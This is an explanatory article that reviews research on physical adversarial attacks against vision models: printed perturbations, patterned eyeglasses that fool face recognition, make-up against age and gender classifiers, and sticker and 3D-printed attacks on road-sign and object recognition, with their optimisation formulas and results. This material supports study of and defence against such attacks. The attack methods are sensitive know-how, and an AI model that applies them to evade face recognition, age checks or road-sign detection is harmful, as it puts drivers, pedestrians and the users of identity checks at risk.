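# Physical attacks on road-sign, face and object recognition, and why attacks on a whole scene differ

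## What a physical attack on a vision model is

A physical attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to something in front of a camera, or to the camera itself, that makes the model give a wrong output. The change can be a sticker on a road sign, a printed pattern on a shirt, a pair of patterned glasses or a beam of light. The attacker does not change the software. In a digital attack, which is the older kind, the attacker edits the numbers in an image file and feeds the file directly to the model.

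Digital and physical attacks both change the input to a trained model, not the model itself. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation, whether it consists of changed pixel values or of paint, cloth or light. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the perturbation is often minimal. That fits digital attacks well but physical attacks rather poorly, because of how a printed pattern becomes pixels in a camera.

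### What the models take in and put out

A camera behind a car's windscreen takes a picture in the rain, with a stop sign at the right and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The picture is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, so the vision model's input is a grid of about 2.8 million numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255.

A classifier turns such a grid into one score for each label on a fixed list. A weather classifier that receives the whole street picture might return 0.94 for "raining" and 0.06 for "dry". A sign classifier usually receives only the square around the sign, which another program cuts out of the picture. It might return 0.98 for "stop" and small scores for the other sign types. Unless the list has an entry for "none of these", the classifier will assign a sign type even to a crop of a hedge.

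A face-attribute classifier works the same way on a crop of the pedestrian's face, but its labels describe a property of the face, such as apparent age or the presence of glasses. A face recognition system instead identifies the person by comparing the face with stored ones.

An object detector takes the whole picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. Here it returns a box around the sign with "stop sign, 0.93" and one around the pedestrian with "person, 0.88", but none for the rain. The software that uses the list normally drops entries below some confidence threshold, so an attacker can make the pedestrian vanish by pushing the confidence below that threshold. A detector considers many overlapping candidate boxes at different scales, and the attacker's pattern has to defeat all those that would catch the pedestrian, which is why NIST rates detectors as harder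 targets than classifiers.

### The digital adversarial example

Training a classifier relies on a loss, J(x, y), a number that is large when the model's scores for a picture x fit badly with the correct label y. The training software calculates how the loss would change with each of the model's internal weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate how the loss would change with the picture. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, with one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss.

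Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, raising it where the gradient is positive and lowering it where the gradient is negative. In the best-known demonstration, ε matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, and GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, still gave the image a different label.

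Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough with a very simple model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n values, the weights have average size m, and each value moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score moves by ε·m·n. For example, a crop of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and a change of 1 in each value, the score moves by 300. If the signs of the changes were random, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 2. The perturbation is strong because tens of thousands of changes, each with a tiny effect, all move the score in the same direction.

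It is less clear how far this explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested one of its predictions, that a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same linear region, a zone of inputs within which the network behaves like one weighted sum. The two lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more region borders than a path in a random direction. The formula works whatever the explanation is. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran it on 50,000 photographs, changing pixel values by at most 2 steps out of 255, and halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a later Google classifier. They also tried many small steps instead of one, recalculating the gradient each time. This iterative version makes finer perturbations and, for small changes, causes more errors.

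### From a file to a print to pixels

All of this assumes that the attacker can change the exact grid of numbers the model receives, which a physical attacker cannot do. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four stages: computing the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking the model. Suppose someone has computed a faint pattern for the stop sign and now wants to print it and stick it on.

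A printer can produce only the colours that its inks and paper allow, and it replaces the others with similar ones. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how far one printer's colours were from those requested by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible, and the printed colours were on average 46 percent less vivid than the requested ones. Part of such an error shifts neighbouring colours in the same way, so some of the contrast between them remains, but a pattern that depends on differences of one or two steps out of 255 has very little contrast to lose.

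Paper narrows the range further, because its white areas absorb some light and its black areas reflect some. A glossy surface adds highlights that hide the pattern beneath them. A low sun or a yellow street lamp multiplies the red, green and blue values by different factors, and a shadow across half the pattern changes the values only in that half.

An attacker's pattern loses detail in the picture as the camera gets farther away. The width of an object in the picture equals the camera's focal length (in pixels) times the object's real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres and only 19 at 40 metres. The sensor averages out any detail smaller than a pixel. In the aerial set-up of Shrestha and colleagues, a decal 2 metres wide held 256 by 256 coloured elements, but each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres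 of it, or about seven elements side by side, so the whole decal was only about 36 pixels wide in the picture. Viewing a flat panel at an angle also removes detail. At 70 degrees from face-on, the panel keeps about a third of its width in the picture, and perspective skews what remains.

The camera's lens blurs fine edges and bends straight lines near the margins of the frame. The sensor adds noise, and most colour sensors record only one of the three colours at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels. Automatic exposure responds to the whole scene, so a bright sky can leave the sign dark. In overexposed areas, every value is recorded as 255 and the differences between them are lost. JPEG and video compression then save space by storing fine detail coarsely, including the fine detail that makes up a faint perturbation. Finally, the software crops and rescales the picture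 to the network's input size. If the crop is one pixel too far to the left, every part of the pattern is one pixel away from where the attacker calculated it would be.

In the simple model, a pixel-exact perturbation works because the direction of each of its thousands of pixel changes matches the sign of a weight. If a sensor merges two neighbouring pixels, one raised by 8 and the other lowered by 8, it records no change. If the pattern shifts sideways, raised values fall on weights that favour lower ones. A block of 20 by 20 pixels that are all raised or all lowered would survive merging or shifting nearly intact, except at its edges.

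Kurakin and colleagues measured this by imitating individual steps in software, using 1,000 photographs with pixel values changed by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale. They counted how many adversarial images the model labelled correctly again after each treatment. Changing brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5 percent of the images made with the one-step formula or its basic iterative version, and for fewer than 20 percent of those aimed at the label the model had considered least likely. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were much more effective, restoring the correct label for up to 80 or 90 percent of the images made iteratively. This is roughly what one would expect, because dimming a picture keeps the perturbation's positive and negative changes in place, whereas blurring mixes them. No treatment restored the correct label for every image, and the cruder one-step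 perturbations survived best.

Coarse, strong patterns therefore work better in physical attacks. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) contrasts digital attacks, which usually keep the perturbation under a fixed limit so that nobody notices it, with physical attacks, which are often conspicuous because they have to survive changes in lighting, pose and distance. The usual physical attack is a patch, a bounded area of strong, visible pattern. Attackers can also prepare for these changes by optimising the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation.

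Physical limits do not always weaken an attack. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted their optimiser to colours that the printer could produce, the simulated decal became more effective against three of six models that label every pixel of an aerial picture, and less effective against two of four object detectors. Their test with real prints on model vehicles produced no successes, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate that the simulation had predicted, because a true rate of up to 13.3 percent would fit the result.

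### What the attacker knows, wants and can reach

A white-box attack uses inside knowledge of the model, such as the weights needed to calculate a gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit pictures and look at the outputs, which may be scores or only final labels. The attacker can either estimate useful changes from many queries or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it carries over to the target. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Perturbations often carry over because different models tend to err on the same adversarial examples. NIST uses "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights, whereas *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses it for attacks that carry over from another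 model.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Targeted attacks are generally harder. The one-step formula above is untargeted because it only raises the loss for the correct label. The attacker can target a chosen label by putting it in place of y and subtracting the step instead of adding it.

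Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. A trial can be a single video frame, a whole drive past a sign or one person at a gate, so the rate means little unless the trial is defined. It also needs a baseline. Shrestha and colleagues took computer-rendered aerial views of vehicles that a model had found without any decal, and digitally inserted either an optimised decal or an ordinary one of the same size. One pixel-labelling model missed the vehicle in 17 percent of views with the ordinary decal and 77 percent with the optimised one. For RetinaNet, a detector, the figures were 3.4 and 5.1 percent, so an ordinary decal on the roof was enough to cause most of its failures.

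Wei and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can reach and change the object, the camera, or the space between them, where light-based attacks operate. The street picture suggests that attacks can also be divided by how much of the view the targeted output depends on.

### The sign and the rain

Suppose the stop sign fills a square of 60 by 60 pixels, or 0.4 percent of the picture. The label "stop sign" depends mostly on this area, and someone who controls the surface of the sign controls what the model receives there. An attack confined to the surface or image area of the thing to be misread is called an object attack. A pattern on the pedestrian's coat or glasses is also an object attack.

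The label "raining" does not depend on one such area. Drops on the windscreen, streaks in the air, reflections on the asphalt and the grey of the sky can all affect it, anywhere in the frame. Carmakers use outputs of this kind. Tesla's driver-assistance system recognises wet weather from images and turns on the wipers, according to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). An attack on an output that depends on the entire camera view is a whole-scene attack. Surveys do not always separate these from attacks on objects; *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes physical attacks as modifying "objects or scenes" and treats them together. The two seem to differ, though, because the person with the sticker can change 0.4 percent of the picture in both cases, and that area holds the evidence for the sign but only a small part of the evidence for rain.

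## Printed photographs and patterned eyeglasses, 2016

Two groups ran the first systematic physical tests of attacks on neural networks in 2016. Kurakin and colleagues could change every pixel of a photograph, but only slightly. They tested whether ordinary digital perturbations still worked when seen through a camera, without adapting them to do so. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) could change only the pixels covered by a pair of eyeglass frames, about 6.5 percent of a face crop, but by any amount. They designed their perturbations to work through a camera.

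### Photographing a printout

Kurakin and colleagues made their perturbations in three ways, all with white-box access to Inception v3. One was the one-step formula of Goodfellow and colleagues. Another was its iterative version, which they call "basic iterative", with steps of size α:

$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y))\}$$

Here X is the original picture and X_N is the picture after N steps. The Clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of the original, so the limit on the total change is the same as in the one-step attack. The "least-likely class" method is a targeted version that aims for the label with the lowest predicted probability for the original picture. Kurakin and colleagues used it to produce more interesting errors. Inception's label list contains many breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from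 one breed of sled dog to another.

They then used an office printer to print pairs of pictures, each a clean photograph and its adversarial version, on sheets with a QR code in every corner. They photographed the sheets with a handheld phone. Software located the four codes, corrected the perspective, and cut out each picture as a square of the original size. If it missed a code, they discarded the whole photo, which usually removed 3 to 6 percent of the pictures. They deliberately avoided careful control of lighting, angle and distance, although they worked in normal indoor light and pointed the phone more or less straight at the page.

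The set-up made the attack easier in one respect, because the software cropped out everything around the printed picture, so the attacker still controlled the classifier's entire input. An attacker who puts a sticker on a real object controls only part of the input.

Plain accuracy is an awkward measure of what the camera does to a perturbation, because the model mislabels some clean pictures anyway and some perturbations never worked in the file. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined a destruction rate, which leaves both groups out:

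$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\;C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}$$

C is 1 if the model labels the picture correctly and 0 if not, and C with a bar is the reverse. T is the transformation applied to the picture, here printing, photographing and cropping. Suppose the model labels 80 of 100 clean pictures correctly, and the perturbation makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. If the model labels 10 of those 50 correctly after they are printed, photographed and cropped, the destruction rate is 20 percent.

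The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the model's top choice was correct. Kurakin and colleagues picked a separate random set of 102 photographs for each row, so the clean figures vary from row to row.

| Method and ε | Clean, file | Adversarial, file | Clean, photo | Adversarial, photo | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, 16 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
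| One-step, 4 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 52.9 | 46.7 |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 72.9 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Basic iterative, 4 | 74.5 | 12.7 | 63.7 | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 71.1 | 60.0 | 72.2 |
| Least-likely class, 4 | 80.4 | 9.8 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 90.3 |

At ε = 16, photographing the printed images reversed the ranking of the methods. The least-likely class method reduced the model's accuracy to 1 percent on the digital files, but accuracy on the photos was 60 percent. The one-step method was the weakest of the three on the files but lost almost none of its effect in the photos. At ε = 4, the model was about as accurate on photos of the least-likely class images as on photos of the clean ones.

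Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations. The later steps of an iterative method adjust to the earlier ones, so the result depends on a precise match between pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. A one-step perturbation involves no such adjustments. Stronger one-step perturbations also survived more often, with the destruction rate falling from 61.1 percent at ε = 2 to 12.5 percent at ε = 16.

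In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures on which the attack had worked especially well in the digital file, with the model at least 80 percent confident in a wrong label. The strongest one-step perturbations survived the camera better in these pictures than in unselected ones. At the same ε, however, the destruction rate rose from 40.4 to 60.0 percent for the basic iterative method and from 72.2 to 87.5 percent for the least-likely class method. The iterative methods seem to have reached very high confidence through delicate adjustments that a camera ruins. An attacker who chooses the perturbation that works best on a computer may therefore choose one of the least likely to survive printing.

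Kurakin and colleagues concluded that someone using the one-step method at ε = 16 could expect the model to mislabel about two thirds of the printed pictures. But the model also mislabelled a fifth of the clean photos, so the perturbation accounts for a difference of about 43 percentage points. The two-thirds figure comes from an accuracy of 36.4 percent on roughly a hundred pictures, which is uncertain by about nine points either way. The destruction rate counts any wrong label as a survival, even for the method that aims at one particular label, so it doesn't measure how often that method produced its target label. Kurakin and colleagues also showed some prints to a phone app that ran a different model, and its labels changed too. They demonstrated this on video and live at a hacking contest, but didn't measure a rate.

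### A face behind printed frames

The networks that Sharif and colleagues attacked were classifiers with one label per known person. In *dodging*, the wearer wants the network to take her for anyone but herself. In *impersonation*, she wants it to take her for one chosen person. If x is a photograph of the wearer, r the perturbation, c her own label and t the target's, the two aims differ only in which loss the attacker pushes, and in which direction:

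$$\text{dodging: } \max_r J(x+r,\,c) \qquad\qquad \text{impersonation: } \min_r J(x+r,\,t)$$

Sharif and colleagues first let the attacker edit any pixel of the face in the image file. Every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. When they printed a perturbation and scanned it, however, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the change the attack needed. Nobody could apply makeup precisely enough to reproduce such small changes either. They therefore limited the changes to eyeglass frames, which can carry strong colours without looking odd on a person.

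A pattern computed for one photograph may fail on another in which the wearer has turned her head slightly. Sharif and colleagues therefore looked for a single pattern that worked on a set of photographs of the wearer, and they shifted and rotated the simulated frames slightly at random at each step of the optimisation. Expectation over transformation, a later and more general method, uses the same idea.

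They then added two penalties. The first, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels of the perturbation differ:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A square of 20 by 20 pixels whose values alternate between 0 and 1 like a chessboard has a total variation of about 550. If the left half is 0 and the right half is 1, the total is 20, because only the 20 pixels along the line between the halves contribute. Minimising this term therefore favours patches of even colour, which a camera can record and which look more like something a person would wear.

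The other penalty is a non-printability score. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette of colours, photographed it to find out what the printer could really produce, and reduced the result to a set P of 30 colours. The score of a pixel with colour p̂ is the product of its distances to all of them:

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

Because the distances are multiplied, one close match is enough: a colour that is in the set has distance 0 to itself and scores 0, however far it is from the other 29. The score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. Printers also shift the colours that they can produce, so Sharif and colleagues recorded which requested colour came out as which printed colour and corrected for it before printing. The full problem for impersonation, over the set S of the wearer's photographs, is then

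$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in S} J(x+r,\,t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

where the constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability count against fooling the network. Both penalties outlived the glasses. Guesmi and colleagues list seven later studies that use total variation, and according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) a well-known attack on stop signs took over the non-printability score. *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a later variant that applies the smoothness penalty only after a delay, which makes the optimisation converge more easily.

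For the physical test, three of the four authors wore the glasses. They printed the fronts on glossy photo paper for about 22 cents a pair and stuck them onto real frames. They attacked two networks, which they had trained to recognise 10 and 143 people, including the three wearers. Each wearer sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. One session was without the frames, to compute the patterns, and the other four covered each combination of network and aim. Both networks recognised all three wearers in every photograph without the frames.

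The success rates below are shares of photographs. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence in the target exceeded a threshold, as an operator might require. Sharif and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger. At these settings, each network still accepted about 92 percent of genuine users.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | With threshold |
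|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C's results on the smaller network come from larger frames, which covered 10 percent of the crop. In normal-sized frames, he never dodged recognition. He was the only person in that network's training photographs who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

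These percentages are less precise than they look, because the photographs in one session show the same person in the same frames at the same spot and are close to repeats of one trial. All six dodging patterns worked in most photographs. Of the six impersonation patterns, four worked in most photographs and two in about one in six. The impersonations are better evidence that the optimised patterns matter, since any odd-looking frames might stop a network from recognising someone, and none of the five sessions used frames with an ordinary pattern as a comparison. When Sharif and colleagues tried dodging on Face++, a commercial face recognition service, randomly coloured glasses were enough for several images. Random colours would be very unlikely to make a network identify wearer A as John Malkovich in every photograph, so the optimised pattern must have caused those matches.

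The conditions were also easy. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression, changing their pose only slightly, in a room without exterior windows. Sharif and colleagues compare this to access control inside a building and say that a street camera would be harder, because the attacker could not choose the light or the distance. They did not ask any bystanders whether the glasses looked suspicious. They tested their other extensions only on image files. On Face++, they impersonated four chosen targets by drawing glasses onto the images and adjusting the colours according to the service's responses, with an average of 25 to 134 queries per target. They also made faces invisible to a widely used face detector.

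Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, claim to have made glasses that are more robust and less conspicuous. Other researchers later used hats, masks and make-up. But *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still describes glasses and stickers as susceptible to variations in how the camera captures them, and adds that not every user can make a good enough copy.

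### Who someone is and what a face looks like

Eyeglasses that make a network misidentify a face don't necessarily change its estimate of the wearer's age. Most research on fooling face-attribute classifiers has used digital attacks.

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes such as "young", "wavy hair" or "wearing lipstick". They trained a separate network for each attribute. Its output f(x) is a single number, positive if the network finds the attribute and negative if not, and on average the networks were wrong on 9.2 percent of the test photographs. To flip an answer, Rozsa and colleagues introduced the fast flipping attribute method:

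$$\eta = -w\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

The perturbation η lowers the score of a face that has the attribute, but the score of a face without it has to be raised. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) restated the method as moving the score towards zero, the border between yes and no. This version does not require the correct label, unlike the one-step formula, and it changes each pixel value in proportion to the gradient instead of by a uniform amount. To find the smallest weight w that flips the answer, the program doubles its step until the label changes and then narrows down the last interval. Rozsa and colleagues accepted a result only if the original and altered pictures scored as nearly the same on a measure of visual similarity.

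Rozsa and colleagues tried this on 1,000 photographs and all 40 networks, or 40,000 combinations. The method turned 13,268 correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 8,345 for the one-step formula with the same search for the smallest step. For the attributes "young" and "big nose", the answer flipped on most photographs, but for "wavy hair" and "wearing necklace" it flipped on none. They considered this resistance surprising, since no network had until then resisted such attacks without special training.

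That resistance may be less than it seems. The method searches along a single direction for each picture, so it could miss perturbations elsewhere. The number of new errors also depended on how the networks were trained, and it rose to 21,218 when Rozsa and colleagues switched to softmax loss, a more common choice. Some attributes were also linked. About 26 percent of the perturbations that flipped "goatee" also flipped "no beard". In the 2018 work, on a network that handled all 40 attributes together, a perturbation that removed "wearing lipstick" from one woman's photograph also removed "attractive" and "heavy makeup".

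Rozsa and colleagues never printed anything, although *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, discusses their method under the heading "Attacks in the real world". Their perturbations were so faint that they had to magnify them 50 times to show them in a figure, and the results of Kurakin and colleagues give little reason to expect such changes to survive being photographed.

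There seems to be no published attack in which someone optimised a pattern against a face-attribute classifier and then printed or wore it. The closest physical evidence is older and involves ordinary make-up. For *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, Chen, Dantcheva and Ross (2014) collected before-and-after photographs from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves up to look like women and 32 women to look like men. A commercial gender classifier labelled 68 percent of the men's photographs as male before the make-up and 7 percent after it. The share of the women's photographs labelled female fell from 100 to 39 percent. Two other classifiers also made many more errors. The make-up was meant to change how people see a face, whereas an adversarial pattern is supposed to fool a model where a person would not be fooled. Chen and colleagues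 point out that people may have had similar difficulties with the same photographs.

The question has some practical importance for age checks on websites. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether seven models judged children to be under 13, before and after software drew stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up on their photographs. Averaged across models and collections of photographs, stubble flipped 21 percent of the correct "under 13" answers and the moustache only 2.5 percent. For the most vulnerable model, stubble flipped 61 percent. Sarridis and colleagues mention reports of underage users getting past an online check with a fake moustache, which would be a very simple physical attack on an attribute classifier. Their own experiment altered only image files, using fixed shapes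 that they had not optimised against any model.

The method behind the glasses is not specific to identity. An attacker could replace the target person's label with "over 18" and leave the rest of the optimisation unchanged, and the frames would cover the same part of the same crop. The printed frames might not work, however, and the success rates for identity may not carry over, because Rozsa and colleagues found large differences between attributes.

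## The dispute over altered road signs, 2017 to 2018

Kurakin and colleagues had pointed a phone roughly straight at a sheet of paper, and the wearers of the patterned glasses had stood at a fixed distance from the camera. A car's camera approaches a stop sign from far away and passes it at an angle, so it records the sign at many sizes and slants. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this movement would defeat the attack. They said a perturbation works only from a limited range of distances, so the car's software would read the sign correctly in most frames and could ignore the few errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

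### A camera on the move

Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car. For 100 of them, they computed perturbations against YOLO, a widely used object detector. They used the one-step formula, its iterative version and an older method called L-BFGS, which searches for a small change that produces the error. To make the attack more likely to succeed, they let the one-step formula change pixel values by 51 out of 255, about three times the largest change that Kurakin and colleagues had printed. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to photographing a full-sized sign 30 inches wide from about 1.8 and 5.4 metres.

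The table shows the share of photographs in which YOLO found a stop sign.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative perturbation more than halved YOLO's detection rate, but at 1.5 metres it had almost no effect. This is weak evidence that distance destroys the attack, because YOLO missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for a perturbation to remove.

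Lu and colleagues also got a contrary result when they computed perturbations for 30 signs against a separate sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO. The one-step perturbation lowered the detection rate from 67 to 47 percent at 0.5 metres and from 30 to 7 percent at 1.5 metres, so it worked better from farther away. With only 30 prints, the second drop is from about nine detected signs to two. They attributed the stronger effect to the patterns being coarse enough for the camera to still resolve at 1.5 metres, and concluded that each perturbation has a distance at which it works best. But the result also suggests that an attacker can partly control that distance.

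For a more realistic test, they fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove a Lincoln MKZ towards it, with a webcam on the windscreen and YOLO processing two frames per second. In one drive, YOLO labelled an altered sign as a sports ball for two frames. Otherwise it did about as well on the altered prints as on the unaltered ones.

Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was probably weak, because it tried to lower every number in the detector's output, including the box coordinates, when only the confidence for "stop sign" mattered. The larger limitation is that all three methods compute each perturbation for a single picture. The experiment shows only that such perturbations usually fail when seen from a moving car. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could make a pattern that works in most views.

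### Optimising for many views at once

Within about a week, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, with a picture of a cat that Inception v3 labelled a desktop computer across a range of scales and rotations. He agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile, since enlarging one perturbed picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. In a picture 300 pixels wide, that moves the outermost pixels by only about 0.3 of a pixel. He solved this by including rescaling and rotation in the optimisation.

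Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation and extended it to solid objects. The attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and t is one simulated way of viewing a picture, such as turning it by 10 degrees and darkening it slightly. The software draws t from the distribution T, and the classifier receives t(x′). P(y\*|t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier then assigns to the attacker's target label y\*. The term after the minus sign measures how much the altered picture differs from the original in the same view. It uses LAB colour coordinates, in which equal distances look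 roughly equally large to people, and λ sets how much weight this difference gets relative to the attack's success. 𝔼 is the average over all views. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so the optimiser draws a new sample of views at each step and follows the average of their gradients.

Suppose an attacker can put two squares on a stop sign and make each one light (+1) or dark (−1). As in Goodfellow and colleagues' simple model, the classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. A positive total, s, means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". The squares fall on different pixels at each camera distance, so their weights change. The percentages are the probabilities of "speed limit", calculated from s with the usual formula, 1/(1+e⁻ˢ).

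| Distance | Weight, left | Weight, right | Left light, right dark | Both light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 | −2 | 5 (99%) | 1 (73%) |
| 15 m | 1 | 3 | −2 (12%) | 4 (98%) |
| 30 m | 1 | 2 | −1 (27%) | 3 (95%) |
| Average log probability | | | −1.15 | −0.13 |

An attacker who considers only the view from 5 metres will make the left square light and the right one dark, because that pattern scores highest there. But at the other two distances the classifier still outputs "stop", so "stop" wins a majority vote over the three views. Two light squares score much lower at 5 metres but produce "speed limit" at all three distances. The logarithm also favours two light squares, because it falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. A very low probability in one view therefore lowers the overall score by more than near-certainty in another can raise it.

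A pattern that works from every view may not exist. If the weights at 15 metres were exactly the reverse of those at 5 metres, any change that helped at one distance would hurt at the other. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger, more visible change. They also noted that no pattern could work under a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

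For a solid object, the attacker controls the colours on its surface, and t is a computer rendering of the object from some angle. In a given pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, which makes the gradient easy to calculate. Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation and also varied the camera distance, the object's position, the background colour, the lighting and the camera noise. They added random errors to the red, green and blue values because the colours of their 3D prints varied between prints. Sharif and colleagues had instead measured the colours their printer produced, a method that works only if the printer is consistent.

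In simulation, they tried 20 target labels on each of 10 objects. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 83.4 percent of views, although the rate was far lower for some combinations. They then 3D-printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", both targets chosen at random, and photographed each 100 times from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and recognised it as a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31, and recognised it as a baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. labsix's announcement of the work, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), says the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", although it was not in 18 of the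 100 photographs.

The turtle is a convincing reply to Lu and colleagues about angles, but a much less convincing one about distance. The simulated camera distance varied by a factor of only 1.2, and the size of the flat pictures by a factor of about 1.6. Lu and colleagues photographed their prints at two distances that differed by a factor of 3, and a car's distance from a sign shrinks by a factor of 8 as it approaches from 40 metres to 5.

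### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worked with full-sized road signs and a wider range of distances. They call their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP₂. It finds the perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p\;+\;NPS\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(x_i+A_i(M\cdot\delta),\;y^*\big)$$

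The mask M is a grid with a 1 for each pixel the attacker may change and a 0 for every other pixel. Multiplying δ by M confines the perturbation to the sign, or to a few patches on it. The first term penalises large changes, and the second is the printability penalty used for the eyeglasses. The last term is the average loss for the target label y\* over pictures xᵢ of the sign, where Aᵢ moves, turns and scales the pattern so that it lines up with the sign in each picture.

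This is the same averaging as in expectation over transformation, but some of the views come from real photographs. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added random crops and changes of brightness in software. They argued that simulation alone can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues replied that taking and preparing so many photographs takes a lot of work, and that it is not obvious how to extend the method to objects that are not flat.

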